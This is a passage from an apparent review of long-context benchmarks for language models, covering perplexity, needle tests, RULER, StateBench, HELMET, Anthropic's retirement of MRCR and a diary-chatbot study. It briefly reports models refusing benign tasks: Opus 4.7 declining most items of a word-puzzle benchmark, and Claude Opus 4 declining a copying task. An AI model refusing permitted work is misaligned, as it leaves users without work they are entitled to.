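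LongPPL can miss uses of distant text that the reference model can't make itself, because the reference model selects which tokens count. Estimates can also rest on little data. *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* used 3,920 key tokens from 50 documents, and *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) left out texts with fewer than 10 key tokens because their scores sometimes became enormous. The method is also of little use for short inputs. When *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compared ways of writing out reasoning, two versions of LongPPL had rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity.

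Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, agree that averaging hides errors, and prove it for copying strings of 0s and 1s. If a transformer of a common type can confidently copy one string at any length, there are other long strings that it copies wrongly even though its log perplexity on them is close to zero. Their example is a string of 0s that ends in a 1. As the string gets longer, the final 1 has less effect on the model's predictions, so the model writes another 0 instead. If the model gives that 1 a probability of one in a thousand, its loss on that symbol is about 10 bits, which adds only 0.01 bits to the average over 1,000 symbols. Tests on a small transformer and on Google's Gemma 3 4B showed the same trend, though Gemma's results were noisy.

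They also argue that choosing better tokens won't fully fix perplexity, because it depends on how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy as well as on how often it is correct. Suppose one model answers 90 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly but always gives its answer a probability of 99.9 percent. Another answers 80 percent correctly and always gives its answer a probability of 80 percent. The first model's average loss is about 1.00 bit per question and the second's is 0.72, so the second has the better perplexity despite making twice as many mistakes. Similarly, a model could retrieve more facts than another at the key tokens and still have a worse LongPPL.

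## What do long-context recall tests measure?

Recall tests score only the answer, so they avoid the averaging that makes perplexity misleading on long inputs. But a model can sometimes find the answer with a shortcut that wouldn't work on a real document. Since 2023, researchers have built a series of tests that each remove a shortcut from earlier ones, though most leave another in place.

### The needle test, RULER and word order

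Greg Kamradt's needle-in-a-haystack test (2023) places a sentence about eating a sandwich in San Francisco (the needle) inside a longer text (the haystack). The default question is "What is the best thing to do in San Francisco?", and the needle repeats nearly all of those words before mentioning the sandwich. The needle contains the whole answer, and the haystack contains no competing answers.

Hsieh and colleagues released RULER in 2024 to test more than search. Mai and Attia (2025), in *HELM Long Context*, count 13 tasks in four families. In miniature, they look like this:

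- Retrieval: many lines each give a number for a word, and the model must report the number for "lime".
- Multi-hop tracing: "A = 512", "B = A" and "C = B" appear far apart, and the model must list every variable that equals 512.
- Aggregation: the model must name the most frequent words in a long list.
- Question answering: the passage that answers an ordinary question sits among many that don't.

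The tracing and aggregation tasks require more than finding one sentence, but the search is still easy. In a tracing item, each step gives the exact string to look for next, and the line containing that string has a fixed format. Each variable also keeps its first value, so the model never has to reject an outdated line.

Word order makes the needle test even easier, because the answer comes right after the phrase that matches the question. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (An, Ma and colleagues, 2024) calls this forward retrieval. A model can find the earlier occurrence of the phrase and copy what follows, the same operation small networks learn in multi-query recall.

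An and colleagues built three probes, with inputs of about 32,000 tokens, that differ in where the answer sits relative to the cue. In the forward probe, the model gets an ID from a database and must return the label and description listed after it. In the backward probe, it gets a line of Python and must name the function containing that line, whose name appears earlier in the text. In the third, it gets a fragment of a sentence and must return the whole sentence, so it has to retrieve text on both sides of the fragment.

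All eight models scored lower on the backward probe than on the forward one. GPT-4 Turbo scored 66.1 backward and 89.6 forward. LongAlign-13B, an open model with near-perfect needle-in-a-haystack scores, got 50.8 and 82.9. The probes also differ in content and scoring. The backward probe uses code, while the forward probe uses database records and counts an answer as correct if either the label or the description matches.

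Training removed much of the weakness. An and colleagues trained a version of Mistral 7B on questions about short segments at random positions in long inputs, and its backward score rose from 20.3 to 83.3. The low score therefore seems to have come more from a lack of training than from a limit on what the model could hold.

### Removing the shared words

*NoLiMa* (Modarressi et al., 2025) removes the matching phrase that links the question to the needle. In a sample item that Chroma reproduces, the question is "Which character has been to Helsinki?" and the needle is "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum." The two share no useful words, so the model has to know that Kiasma is in Helsinki and make that connection while it searches.

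Models did significantly worse on such items as inputs got longer. Chroma objects that 72.4 percent of the pairs require outside knowledge of this kind, so the test mixes knowledge with retrieval. This is a problem for a single score, since a model might fail because it doesn't know where the museum is. It is much less of a problem if testers compare each model's score on long inputs with its own score on short ones. A model that connects Yuki with Helsinki in a short text has the knowledge, so if it fails in a long one, the length is probably the cause.

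An item like this still has only one plausible answer in the text. A real contract or email thread may have several.

### Near-identical replies and long edge lists

In multi-round coreference resolution, or MRCR, the model has to pick one of several replies to similar requests. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a poem about rain, then a story about rain, another poem about rain, a letter about snow, and a third poem about rain. The last request is to repeat the second poem about rain. All three poems match the phrase "poem about rain", so the model must also use their order. *Trace as State* (2026) describes the updated version, MRCRv2, as binding the final request to the correct earlier exchange. MRCRv2 is the harder test that Anthropic cited for Claude Opus 4.6.

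The candidates are still easy to identify as a group, so a model can collect every reply to a request for a rain poem, count to the second one and copy it. It doesn't have to combine the poems or work out whether the second replaced the first.

OpenAI's GraphWalks removes the copying. The input is a long list of one-way links between points with random names, and the model must carry out a breadth-first search, which visits everything one step from a starting point, then everything two steps away, and so on. Here is a list of six links:

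4f→a1, a1→09, c7→4f, a1→d2, 4f→c7, 09→4f

From 4f, one step leads to a1 and c7. The second step leads from a1 to 09 and d2, and from c7 only back to 4f, so the points first reached at two steps are 09 and d2. No single line contains this answer, and all the lines look alike, so the model can't tell which ones matter until it has followed others.

Even so, each step is an exact forward lookup, from the first name on a line to the second, much like following the chains in Allen-Zhu's Depo. A model that reasons in writing can also list the points it has reached. And the links never change, so every line stays true throughout the input.

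Chroma raises a different problem with GraphWalks. Testers lengthen the input by adding links, which also gives the model a bigger graph to search, so it's hard to tell which change caused a drop in scores. Latent List, a task by Vodrahalli and colleagues (2024), handles this better. The model follows a fixed number of operations on a Python list, and the tester lengthens the input with filler. Filler made of extra operations that cancelled each other out lowered scores more than print statements did.

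### Chroma's changes to the needle and the haystack

Chroma sells retrieval software, which picks out a few relevant passages so that a model doesn't have to read everything. This gives it a commercial interest in showing that models are unreliable on long inputs, but it published its code, so others can check the results. The 18 models it tested date from 2025 or earlier and include GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5.

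In its main experiments, Chroma kept the question and the needle fixed and changed only the amount of irrelevant text, which avoids the problem with GraphWalks. It ran each combination at eight input lengths and 11 needle positions. The needle's position made no notable difference, although earlier research had found that models had trouble with information in the middle of long inputs.

In the first experiment, Chroma wrote eight needles that answered the same question, with wording that ranged from more to less similar to the question's. It measured the similarity with embedding models, which turn texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. On short inputs, the better models could find even the least similar needles. As the input grew, their accuracy fell faster on those needles than on the more similar ones. This supports NoLiMa's result, and a missing fact about museums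 can't explain it here.

The second experiment added distractors. Models were asked for the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate, and the needle said it was to write every week. The four distractors were a professor's best tip, the college classmate's worst tip, a tip from a high-school classmate, and a tip the narrator no longer believed. Adding one distractor lowered scores, and adding all four lowered them further. When the haystack was made of research papers, wrong answers most often gave the college classmate's worst tip or the high-school classmate's tip.

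When they failed, Claude models tended to say they couldn't find an answer, while GPT models often gave a wrong one confidently. Both responses count as failures in a recall score, but a user who asks an agent whether it has permission to delete something is much better off with the first.

The haystack results are harder to interpret. If models find a needle because it looks out of place, they should do worse when it fits its surroundings. That happened in a haystack of Paul Graham's essays, where models found needles about research papers more easily than needles about writing. In a haystack of research papers, they found both kinds about equally well. Chroma tested only these two subjects and drew no general conclusion.

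Chroma also shuffled the sentences of the haystack, and all 18 models did better on the shuffled text. This is surprising because a needle interrupts the argument of an ordered text, which should make it easier to find. Chroma doesn't know the reason but suggests that the structure of a text may affect how attention works on it. Real documents have a logical order, so a test that fills its haystack with unrelated sentences could be somewhat too easy.

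In another experiment, models only had to copy a text that repeated one word, with a single different word somewhere in it, such as "apples" among thousands of "apple". Every model got worse as the text grew to 10,000 words. Some kept repeating the word until they hit their output limit, and some produced words that weren't in the text.

Copying a long run of identical words may measure counting more than memory, which would make these results weaker evidence against long-context memory than they appear. The transformers that Jelassi and colleagues studied kept their place while copying by matching the last few tokens they had written. In a long run of identical words, those tokens match everywhere, so this method can't track the model's position. The results also depend on whether the model is willing to do the task. Claude Opus 4 declined 2.89 percent of the time, in some cases citing concerns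 about reproducing copyrighted material.

Chroma's most realistic experiment used LongMemEval, a set of questions about past conversations between a user and an assistant. Models received either the full history (about 113,000 tokens) or just the relevant parts (about 300 tokens). All the models did significantly better with the short version. Reasoning before answering raised scores on both versions, but a gap remained. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly answered that two dates were missing from the history.

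### Finding the latest update or following a chain of changes

Most of the tests so far rely on information that stays true throughout the input, but *StateBench* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, uses information that changes. Ai2 gives the example of a mystery novel in which John hands Mary a knife just before a murder. A reader who remembers only that John had a knife will suspect the wrong person.

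According to the accompanying paper, *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), each item gives some variables their starting values, then lists between 8 and 64,000 updates, and the model must give the final values. A program first writes a version in which each update either swaps the values of two variables or sets one variable to a new value. It then makes easier versions by replacing the swaps, keeping the same variables and the same positions for the updates.

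Suppose a starts at 3, b at 7 and c at 1, and that only the last digit counts when a sum passes 9.

| Version | Updates | Final a, b, c |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps | Swap a and b; set c to 5; swap b and c | 7, 5, 3 |
| Increments | Add 4 to a and 6 to b; set c to 5; add 2 to b and 8 to c | 7, 5, 3 |
| New values | Set a to 7 and b to 3; set c to 5; set b to 5 and c to 3 | 7, 5, 3 |
| Write-once | Set each variable to its starting value again | 3, 7, 1 |

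Write-once items test ordinary recall, since any line about a variable gives the answer. In the new-values version, the model must find the latest line about each variable and can ignore the rest. With increments, it must take the last fixed value the variable was given and add every later increment, in any order. With swaps, the model must follow the order of the operations, and a variable's current value may have passed through a dozen other variables.

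Small error rates compound quickly along such a chain. With 16 variables and 10,000 random swaps, a given value moves about 1,250 times. A model that follows each move correctly 99.9 percent of the time would follow all of them correctly only 29 percent of the time. By contrast, finding the latest value takes one step, however long the input is.

The researchers tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which were among the newest models available. All four did well on write-once and new-values items. On increments and swaps, their accuracy fell to chance between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Models now pass recall tests at far greater lengths.

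*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* suggests a reason. It examined how models work internally and found that they retrieve and combine the relevant information only once the question is clear, rather than updating a picture of the situation as they read. This method works well for finding the last update but poorly for following thousands of swaps.

StateBench also shows an advantage of fixed-state designs that recall tests alone would miss. Recall needs a memory that grows with the number of items, which favours attention. Tracking swaps among 16 variables needs only enough memory for 16 values, however long the input, so a fixed-state design suits it. The researchers trained small networks on problems with up to 256 updates and tested them on problems with up to 64,000. Gated DeltaNet, a fixed-state model, kept perfect accuracy on the three easier versions. Transformers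 began to fail on longer inputs, some immediately and others at about ten times the training length, and they never fully learned the swaps even at the lengths they trained on.

As with recall, however, a design's potential is a poor guide to what it will learn from ordinary text. Gated DeltaNet learned the swaps at the training lengths, and a version that allows a wider range of changes to its memory handled about ten times as many updates. But the text-trained language models the researchers tested, including a 7-billion-parameter hybrid with this version of Gated DeltaNet, all scored at chance on swaps at every length.

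The wording of an item also made a big difference. Each StateBench item comes in six formats, including spreadsheet edits and the style of RULER's tasks. Small models were nearly perfect on write-once items in RULER's style, but close to chance when the same items were written as spreadsheet edits. Foma (2026), an AI agent that publishes its own notes, repeated this comparison with three small public models and 76 items. The smallest model scored 85 percent in RULER's style and 25 percent on spreadsheet edits, where guessing would give 20 percent. The largest scored 100 and 88 percent. This check was informal, but its results agree with the paper's. The RULER-style versions were longer, so length can't explain the gap.

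A RULER score therefore partly reflects how well RULER's phrasing suits a model. Phrasing is less likely to explain the failure on swaps. The published score for each model trained on text is its best across the six formats, and these scores were still no better than guessing.

Swaps may seem artificial, so the researchers examined Python functions from CruxEval, a benchmark of code understanding, to find out whether real programs make similar demands. For each function, they counted the steps at which changing a variable's value could affect the final output. The counts clustered at two extremes. In some functions hardly any steps mattered, as in the easier StateBench items, and in others nearly all did, as with increments and swaps. This is decent evidence that code requires both kinds of tracking, though the analysis didn't cover prose.

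Most instructions to an agent probably resemble the new-values version. If Summer Yue first forbids deletions, then allows them, then forbids them again, the agent needs only her latest message. But suppose she exempts one folder, renames it, moves its emails to another folder and asks for the exemption to follow them. The agent must then follow the whole chain of changes to know what it may delete.

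### Which tests still separate the models?

The needle test was nearly saturated by early 2024, when open models with 7 billion parameters had near-perfect scores. RULER lasted longer. In September 2025, Mai and Attia chose two of its question-answering tasks, along with OpenAI's version of MRCR, for a leaderboard, and said that recent models had not yet saturated many of the benchmarks they selected.

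By October 2026, models had little room left to improve on recall tasks. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, and Gemini 3.5 Flash on inputs of 512,000 tokens. These models roughly saturated the recall tasks, which came from RULER and HELMET, another long-context benchmark. The strongest open models scored above 90 percent at 128,000 tokens.

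MRCR may not separate the leading models for long, because scores on it are rising fast. Opus 4.6's score left room for improvement, but it was about four times that of the earlier Sonnet 4.5, and newer models have since replaced both. On StateBench, the four frontier models already do well on the two easier versions, so only the increments and swaps still test them.

Yen and colleagues found the same divide with different tasks. These included tracking piles of coins, buy and sell orders in a market, and balls under cups as someone swaps the cups. Models that were nearly perfect at recall often did no better on these tasks than simple strategies such as guessing, and sometimes did worse. With only 50 samples per task, small differences between the models mean little, but noise is unlikely to explain a failure to beat guessing.

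The limits on the models' reasoning may explain part of this. Yen and colleagues gave reasoning models 16,000 extra tokens to reason in. One Qwen model tried to write out every cup swap and ran out of tokens soon after swap 817. When the researchers varied the limit for open models, scores sometimes rose between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens but levelled off by 32,000. They conclude that more thinking isn't enough. But 32,000 tokens may still be too few to write out every swap in a 128,000-token input, so this result doesn't show what a model could do with enough tokens.

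Yen and colleagues also told the models not to solve these tasks by writing code. A coding agent could track cups perfectly with a short program, so a low score doesn't prove that it would fail at such a job in practice. They imposed the rule because many real situations are too loosely structured to turn into a program. That reason seems right for an email thread full of exceptions, but less so for an order book.

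Even among tests of tracking, a model's score on one test can't replace its score on another. Yen and colleagues compared the rankings of 23 models across their tasks. The rankings from most of the tracking tasks agreed moderately well with one another. The cup task looks like the purest test of tracking, but its rankings had a low correlation with those from all the other tracking tasks.

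## Do long-context test scores predict work on real documents?

A test can separate models cleanly and still rank them in the wrong order for someone who has contracts to review. Researchers rarely checked recall tests against realistic work until Yen, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *HELMET*, ran 59 models on both, with inputs from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. One of their seven categories was synthetic recall. The other six are closer to jobs that people give models:

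- Answering questions from search results. One or two passages support the answer, and the others are results for the same question that don't contain it.
- Answering with citations. The model must also name the passages that support each sentence.
- Re-ranking. The model sorts passages by their relevance to a query.
- Learning from examples. The input is a long list of labelled items, and the model must label a new one. The labels are arbitrary numbers, so only the examples reveal what they mean.
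- Answering questions about novels and film scripts.
- Summarising novels and sets of legal documents.

In several of the novels the characters have new names, which makes it harder for a model to answer from its memory of the book.

The researchers had to repair their criterion before they could judge any proxy by it. Earlier benchmarks scored summaries with ROUGE, which counts the wording a summary shares with a reference summary. When GPT-4o read up to 128,000 tokens of a novel instead of 8,000, its ROUGE score only rose from 15.9 to 17.0. The researchers then had a model compare each summary with the reference claim by claim, and on this measure GPT-4o rose from 13.6 to 32.9. Measured by ROUGE, reading sixteen times as much of the book hardly helps, so even a very good proxy would have looked useless. (The judge was itself a version of GPT-4o, but it agreed well with human graders.)

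### Saturation and distractors

Yen, Gao and colleagues computed rank correlations at 128,000 tokens for the 35 models trained to follow instructions. The original needle test had a correlation of no more than 0.8 with any realistic category, and RULER's average score had a correlation below 0.85 with every one. Harder recall tasks correlated more strongly, especially one from RULER that surrounds the target with similar needles. Question answering from search results had the strongest correlations. Scores on HotpotQA, which requires combining two passages, rose almost linearly with scores on questions about novels.

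The researchers call the synthetic tests poor predictors. A correlation of 0.8, which would count as strong in many fields, is inflated here because the set mixed very weak models with very strong ones. The set's 35 models are also too few to tell similar proxies apart.

The needle test was a poor predictor mainly because most models scored either near 100 or near zero on it. The table shows scores at 128,000 tokens for the seven models that the researchers compare most closely.

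| Model | Planted sentence | Questions from search results | Re-ranking | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 100.0 | 70.2 | 50.0 | 44.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36.2 | 71.1 | 59.7 | 43.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100.0 | 56.2 | 24.5 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100.0 | 59.5 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 100.0 | 57.3 | 14.6 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 100.0 | 47.4 | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2-57B | 36.0 | 12.7 | 0.0 | 1.1 |

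Five models score 100, although GPT-4o is far better than the other four at re-ranking and citing. The remaining two both score 36, but one is among the best models at everything else and the other is the worst.

Gemini's needle score fell from 96 to 34 between 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, while its score on questions from search results barely changed. A model that couldn't find a fact in a long input could not have scored 71.1 on those questions, so something about the needle test itself probably caused the drop. An evaluator who required models to pass the needle test would have rejected one of the two best models in the table.

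Search results make better haystacks because every passage relates to the question. But this probably isn't the only reason HotpotQA predicted other scores well. It shares a short-answer format with the questions about novels, and HELMET's correlations don't control for general capability. HotpotQA's inputs are also partly synthetic, since a program picks and shuffles the passages, so its success supports using realistic distractors more than it counts against generated tests.

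### More than one ability

Scores in the realistic categories weren't closely related to one another either. Citation and learning from examples, in particular, correlated poorly with most of the other categories. At 128,000 tokens, Jamba-1.5-Mini scored 91.0 at learning from examples and 3.1 on citation, while Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 28.1 and 31.7. Even within the citation task, scores for correct answers were only loosely related to scores for citing the right passages.

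This puts a limit on what any proxy can do. If two real tasks correlate at r, no test can correlate with both of them at more than

√((1 + r) / 2)

For r = 0.3 the limit is about 0.81. A single score meant to predict both citing and learning from examples would face this limit however good the test was. So part of the shortfall that Yen, Gao and colleagues attribute to synthetic tasks comes from using one number to measure several abilities. They similarly conclude that developers should test a range of tasks, and they suggest questions from search results for quick checks during development.

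These categories may not all measure separate abilities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55.4 on answering questions from search results at only 8,000 tokens, while Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, scored 70.8. Claude probably lost points for how it responded, for example by declining to answer or answering in an unexpected form, rather than for reading the text less well. The researchers likewise suspect that heavy training to follow instructions makes the commercial models worse at learning from examples. Quirks like these lower the correlations between categories even if the categories all depend on the same ability.

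### Telling length apart from skill

A model may do badly on a long document because it can't do the task at any length. HELMET includes shorter inputs, which make it possible to check for this. At 8,000 tokens, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B had similar citation scores of 45.4 and 44.3. At 128,000 tokens, GPT-4o still scored 44.3, but Llama had fallen to 7.5. The gap at 128,000 tokens is therefore almost entirely due to length. Llama's needle score was nevertheless 100 at every length.

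Dividing a model's score on long inputs by its score on short ones only makes sense when the extra text is irrelevant. A longer list of examples gives a model more to learn from, and Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 71.3 to 83.9 with more examples.

Longer inputs usually contain more distractors too, so a falling score could still reflect a failure to find the relevant information. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tests whether length hurts performance even when retrieval succeeds. The researchers took short problems in mathematics, question answering and coding, and added filler between the necessary information and the question. The information came at the start of the input, where models find it most easily, and the question came at the end. Models got worse at the problems even when they could retrieve everything they needed, a loss that a recall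 test can't detect.

A test can also use long inputs without measuring the effect of length. *CoPE* (2026) compares methods of encoding token positions, partly on Math Find, a numerical look-up task from the InfiniteBench benchmark. Every method scored about 35 percent at every length from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, so something other than input length caused the models' errors.

Long-context scores don't just reflect general capability, at least among the models in *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026), which differ in small design choices. No standard short test correlated strongly with HELMET or RULER at 32,000 tokens. Models this similar probably differ less in general capability than the ones in HELMET, which would weaken such correlations anyway. Still, a developer choosing between similar designs can't rely on short tests. One component, a normalisation step inside attention, made training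 more stable but damaged long-context performance.

### Later comparisons

The leading models in HELMET were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5, which their developers have long since replaced. Newer studies disagree about how poorly synthetic tests predict performance on real documents.

*CoPE* reports results consistent with HELMET's. The methods it compares differed significantly on realistic tasks, but their scores on RULER's needle tasks were again saturated, with all of them nearly perfect from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens.

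*A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025) argues that a needle should belong to the text around it, since models may otherwise find it by a shortcut. It introduces LongBioBench, a generated test built on that principle. Scores on LongBioBench correlated at 0.853 with scores on HELMET, which uses realistic tasks, but at only 0.559 with scores on RULER, another synthetic test. This suggests that generating a test with a program doesn't in itself make it a bad proxy.

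*A Decomposition Perspective to Long-context Reasoning for LLMs* (2026) seems to contradict HELMET outright. It introduces a set of small probes, each testing one basic skill, and compares scores on them with the average score on several real benchmarks. The needle probe correlated at 0.95 with that average, and a probe with interfering information correlated at 0.94.

Part of the disagreement is arithmetic. Yen, Gao and colleagues correlated each proxy with one category at a time, while the newer study correlated its probes with an average, and averaging removes much of what is peculiar to each task. Suppose a proxy correlates at 0.8 with each of six real tasks, which correlate at 0.7 with one another. Its correlation with the average of the six is

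0.8 / √((1 + 5 × 0.7) / 6) = 0.92

The same test could therefore look mediocre in one study and excellent in the other. The 0.92 is more relevant to someone choosing a model for general office work, and the 0.8 to someone choosing one for a particular job.

Averaging doesn't explain everything, because another probe in the newer study, which requires combining several sources, correlated at 0.99 with a single benchmark, Loong. Large differences in ability among the models may have raised the correlations, but not every test ranked the models the same way. GSM-infinite, a generated test from other researchers, correlated at 0.70 with the real average, and Oolong-synth, the generated half of a benchmark called Oolong, at only 0.17. The correlation doesn't show whether Oolong-synth is a bad test or tests something that the chosen real benchmarks hardly require. The newer study's researchers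 designed the probes that did best, so a test by someone else on different models and documents would be useful.

Some realistic tests remained difficult after models had mastered plain recall. *CL-bench* (2026) consists of 1,899 tasks based on 500 long texts written by experts in various fields. Each task requires the model to learn something new from the text and apply it. Ten leading models of the time solved 17.2 percent of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 percent.

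These scores may understate how much the models learned. The benchmark has 31,607 grading criteria, about 17 per task. If a task counts as solved only when an answer meets all of them, a model that meets each criterion 92 percent of the time, independently of the others, would solve only about a quarter of the tasks. That low score would still matter to someone who needs whole tasks done properly, but it wouldn't mean the model can't learn from a document.

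When a test uses real documents, a model may also answer from memory. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) draws on an unofficial audit of CL-bench that traced 836 of the tasks, or 44 percent, to public documents a model may have seen in training. The tasks were still hard for the study's model, which solved 9.0 percent of them at first and 14.1 percent after training on real documents with contents altered to prevent it from answering from memory.

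### Why Anthropic dropped MRCR

In 2026 Anthropic replaced Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.7, which did much worse on one synthetic long-context test and much better on another. The tests were MRCR, in which the model must repeat one of eight replies to near-identical requests, and GraphWalks, in which it searches a long list of links. The table gives scores out of 100 for both models and the next one, Opus 4.8.

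| Test | Input length, tokens | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR | 128,000–256,000 | 91.9 | 59.2 | not given |
| MRCR | 524,000–1,024,000 | 78.3 | 32.2 | not given |
| GraphWalks, search | 256,000 | 61.1 | 76.9 | 85.9 |
| GraphWalks, search | about 1 million | 16.3 | 40.3 | 68.1 |
| GraphWalks, parents | 256,000 | 95.4 | 93.6 | 99.3 |
| GraphWalks, parents | about 1 million | 48.6 | 56.6 | 83.3 |

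(In the parents version, the model must list every point that links directly to a given one.)

The GraphWalks scores come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, a report on the model's testing. The MRCR scores for Opus 4.6 come from Anthropic's card for that model. The MRCR scores for Opus 4.7 are second-hand, from a table by AllThings.How and the blog post *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, which give the same numbers. *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, also gives 59.2 for the shorter inputs.

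On GraphWalks, the model's score at one million tokens rose from 16.3 to 40.3. The figures often given for that length, about 39 and 59, are averages over the two lengths, which have 100 problems each, so they understate the model's improvement at one million tokens.

Nobody outside Anthropic knows why the MRCR scores fell. Opus 4.6 got the scores in the table with a fixed allowance of 64,000 tokens for reasoning, which Opus 4.7 doesn't offer, and Mowshowitz suspects that this made the difference. That can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 4.6 still scored 93.0 on the shorter inputs and 76.0 on the longer ones when it set its own amount of reasoning at the highest effort setting. But Opus 4.7 may reason less than Opus 4.6 did under those conditions, and Mowshowitz traces several of its other weak results to this. In that case, Opus 4.7 could still be able to tell the replies apart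 but reason too little to do so, and users would still get wrong replies.

Some users thought Opus 4.7 was less willing to do pointless tasks, and it refused more than half of the items in one independent tester's word-puzzle benchmark. However, it got better at searching a list of meaningless codes, which is at least as pointless as repeating a poem.

Boris Cherny of Anthropic wrote on X that the company had kept MRCR in the card "for scientific honesty" but was phasing it out. He said that MRCR stacks up distractors to trick the model, which isn't how people use long inputs, and that Anthropic cares more about applied ability than about retrieving needles. He called GraphWalks a better signal of applied reasoning and said future cards would include it instead of MRCR. OpenAI published the versions of both tests that Anthropic used.

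The timing supports Cherny's account. Anthropic had already left MRCR out of its card for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier and more capable model. hugobowne's *Section 6*, a summary of that card, lists only GraphWalks under long context. Anthropic then published the bad MRCR scores for Opus 4.7 when it could have left them out. The card for Opus 4.8 has no MRCR scores, as Cherny had said. But nobody has seen the scores for Mythos Preview, so they could also have been bad.

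There are other reasons to distrust MRCR. The older Sonnet 4.5 scored 10.8 on the shorter inputs and 18.5 on the longer ones, which is a strange result for a test of long-context ability. And coding scores rose while MRCR fell. Opus 4.7 went from 53.4 to 64.3 percent on SWE-bench Pro, a set of realistic software tasks. Users whom Mowshowitz quotes were often pleased too. One said that coding sessions now stayed on track at 400,000 to 500,000 tokens, and another that this was the first model to consistently understand a long unpublished story. The story was 160 kilobytes, or roughly 40,000 tokens, which is much shorter than the inputs on which MRCR scores fell. (Anthropic's own announcement, *Claude Opus 4.7*, quotes customers praising its work on long-running tasks, but a company picks the customers it quotes.)

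Cherny's first reason is the weaker of the two. HELMET found that distractors made recall tests better predictors of realistic work, and its best predictor, answering questions from search results, contains many distractors. Near-identical passages are also common in practice. A lawyer may have eight drafts of one clause, and a coding agent that reopens a file after every edit fills its context with slightly different copies. Which version contained a given passage is a normal question in both cases. GraphWalks, by contrast, consists of links between random codes, which ordinary documents don't contain.

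His second reason would be a good one if GraphWalks did predict applied ability better. Cherny's evidence is that Anthropic has seen the model do very well on long-context code internally, which outsiders can't check. The best public evidence is weak. *TrajLong* (2026) compares long-context tests with agent tasks across five variants of one 14-billion-parameter model:

- MRCR correlated at 0.72 with BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure facts on the web, and negatively with two SWE-bench coding tests.
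- GraphWalks correlated at 0.70 with MCP-Atlas, a test of using software tools, and at 0.30 with WebArena, a test of using websites.
- CorpusQA, which requires gathering evidence from many places, correlated at 0.70 and 0.50 with the two coding tests.

Opus 4.7's results fit this pattern surprisingly well. Its coding scores rose while its MRCR score fell, and its BrowseComp score also fell, from 83.7 to 79.3 percent. If the pattern is real, MRCR predicts coding poorly and search fairly well, and whether Anthropic should have dropped it depends on what people use Claude for. But two unrelated rankings of five models correlate at 0.7 or more about one time in nine, and *TrajLong* compares many pairs of tests, so a few such correlations would appear by chance.

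The fall in search scores is also uncertain. Opus 4.7 also scored lower than Opus 4.6 on DeepSearchQA, another search test (89.1 against 91.3). But when Anthropic reran both models for the Opus 4.8 card with different settings, Opus 4.7 was slightly ahead (89.4 against 88.7), a difference well within the margin of error. Anthropic has changed its set-up for BrowseComp too, so the older comparison may not be reliable.

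Dropping MRCR also makes Anthropic's claims harder to check. Some of the longest MRCR problems exceed the one-million-token limit for outside users, but leaving those out changed Opus 4.6's score by less than one point, so outsiders can come close to reproducing it. All the one-million-token GraphWalks problems exceed the limit, so outsiders cannot reproduce Opus 4.8's score of 68.1 on them.

Comparisons with competitors on GraphWalks are uncertain for a different reason. Anthropic noticed that the right answer to many problems is an empty list, and that the published scoring method gives this answer zero. Anthropic corrected the scoring for its own models but took its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from OpenAI's announcement. If OpenAI used the published method, GPT-5.5's score of 45.4 on the longest searches understates its performance and isn't comparable with Claude's.

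If a developer can retire a test after a model does badly on it, the tests that remain will tend to show improvement whether or not the models improve. Saturation would be a good reason to retire MRCR, and Opus 4.6 came close to saturating it on the shorter inputs, but Opus 4.7 scored well below that level. Anthropic could easily have kept publishing the MRCR score beside GraphWalks, with Cherny's objections attached.

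Someone could settle the dispute fairly easily by giving Opus 4.6 and 4.7 the same long files of successive contract drafts and asking what a particular draft said about a particular clause. If Opus 4.7 gets more of these questions wrong, the MRCR results reflected a real weakness. If the two models do equally well, Anthropic was right to stop using MRCR.

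## What happened when proxies were checked against people's use of models?

A test question about one clause in one draft of a contract specifies exactly what the model should look for. People who chat with an assistant are rarely that specific, and people who need expert help may not know what to ask. Two field studies published in 2026 compared test scores with what happened when people used the models, one with a diary chatbot and the other in a biology laboratory.

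### Testing an assistant's memory with direct questions

Researchers usually test an assistant's memory by giving it a record of old conversations and asking for a fact from them. LongMemEval, which Chroma used, is typical. It has 500 artificial chat histories of about 48 sessions each, with roughly one expert-written question per history. A question in this format might be "What upbeat artist did the system recommend?", with "Bruno Mars" as the answer.

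This makes grading easy, but *MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) points out that LongMemEval and similar papers never checked whether their test scores predict users' experience. To find out, the study had 40 people talk to Luke, a diary chatbot built on GPT-4.1-mini, from November 2025 to February 2026. The participants rated their 1,872 sessions for satisfaction from 1 to 7.

Each session used one of seven memory set-ups, chosen at random. All seven gave the model a short summary of earlier conversations. Three also added the most important 10 percent of the earlier messages, the most important 50 percent, or all of them. Another three searched those same pools and added the ten messages closest to what the user had just written.

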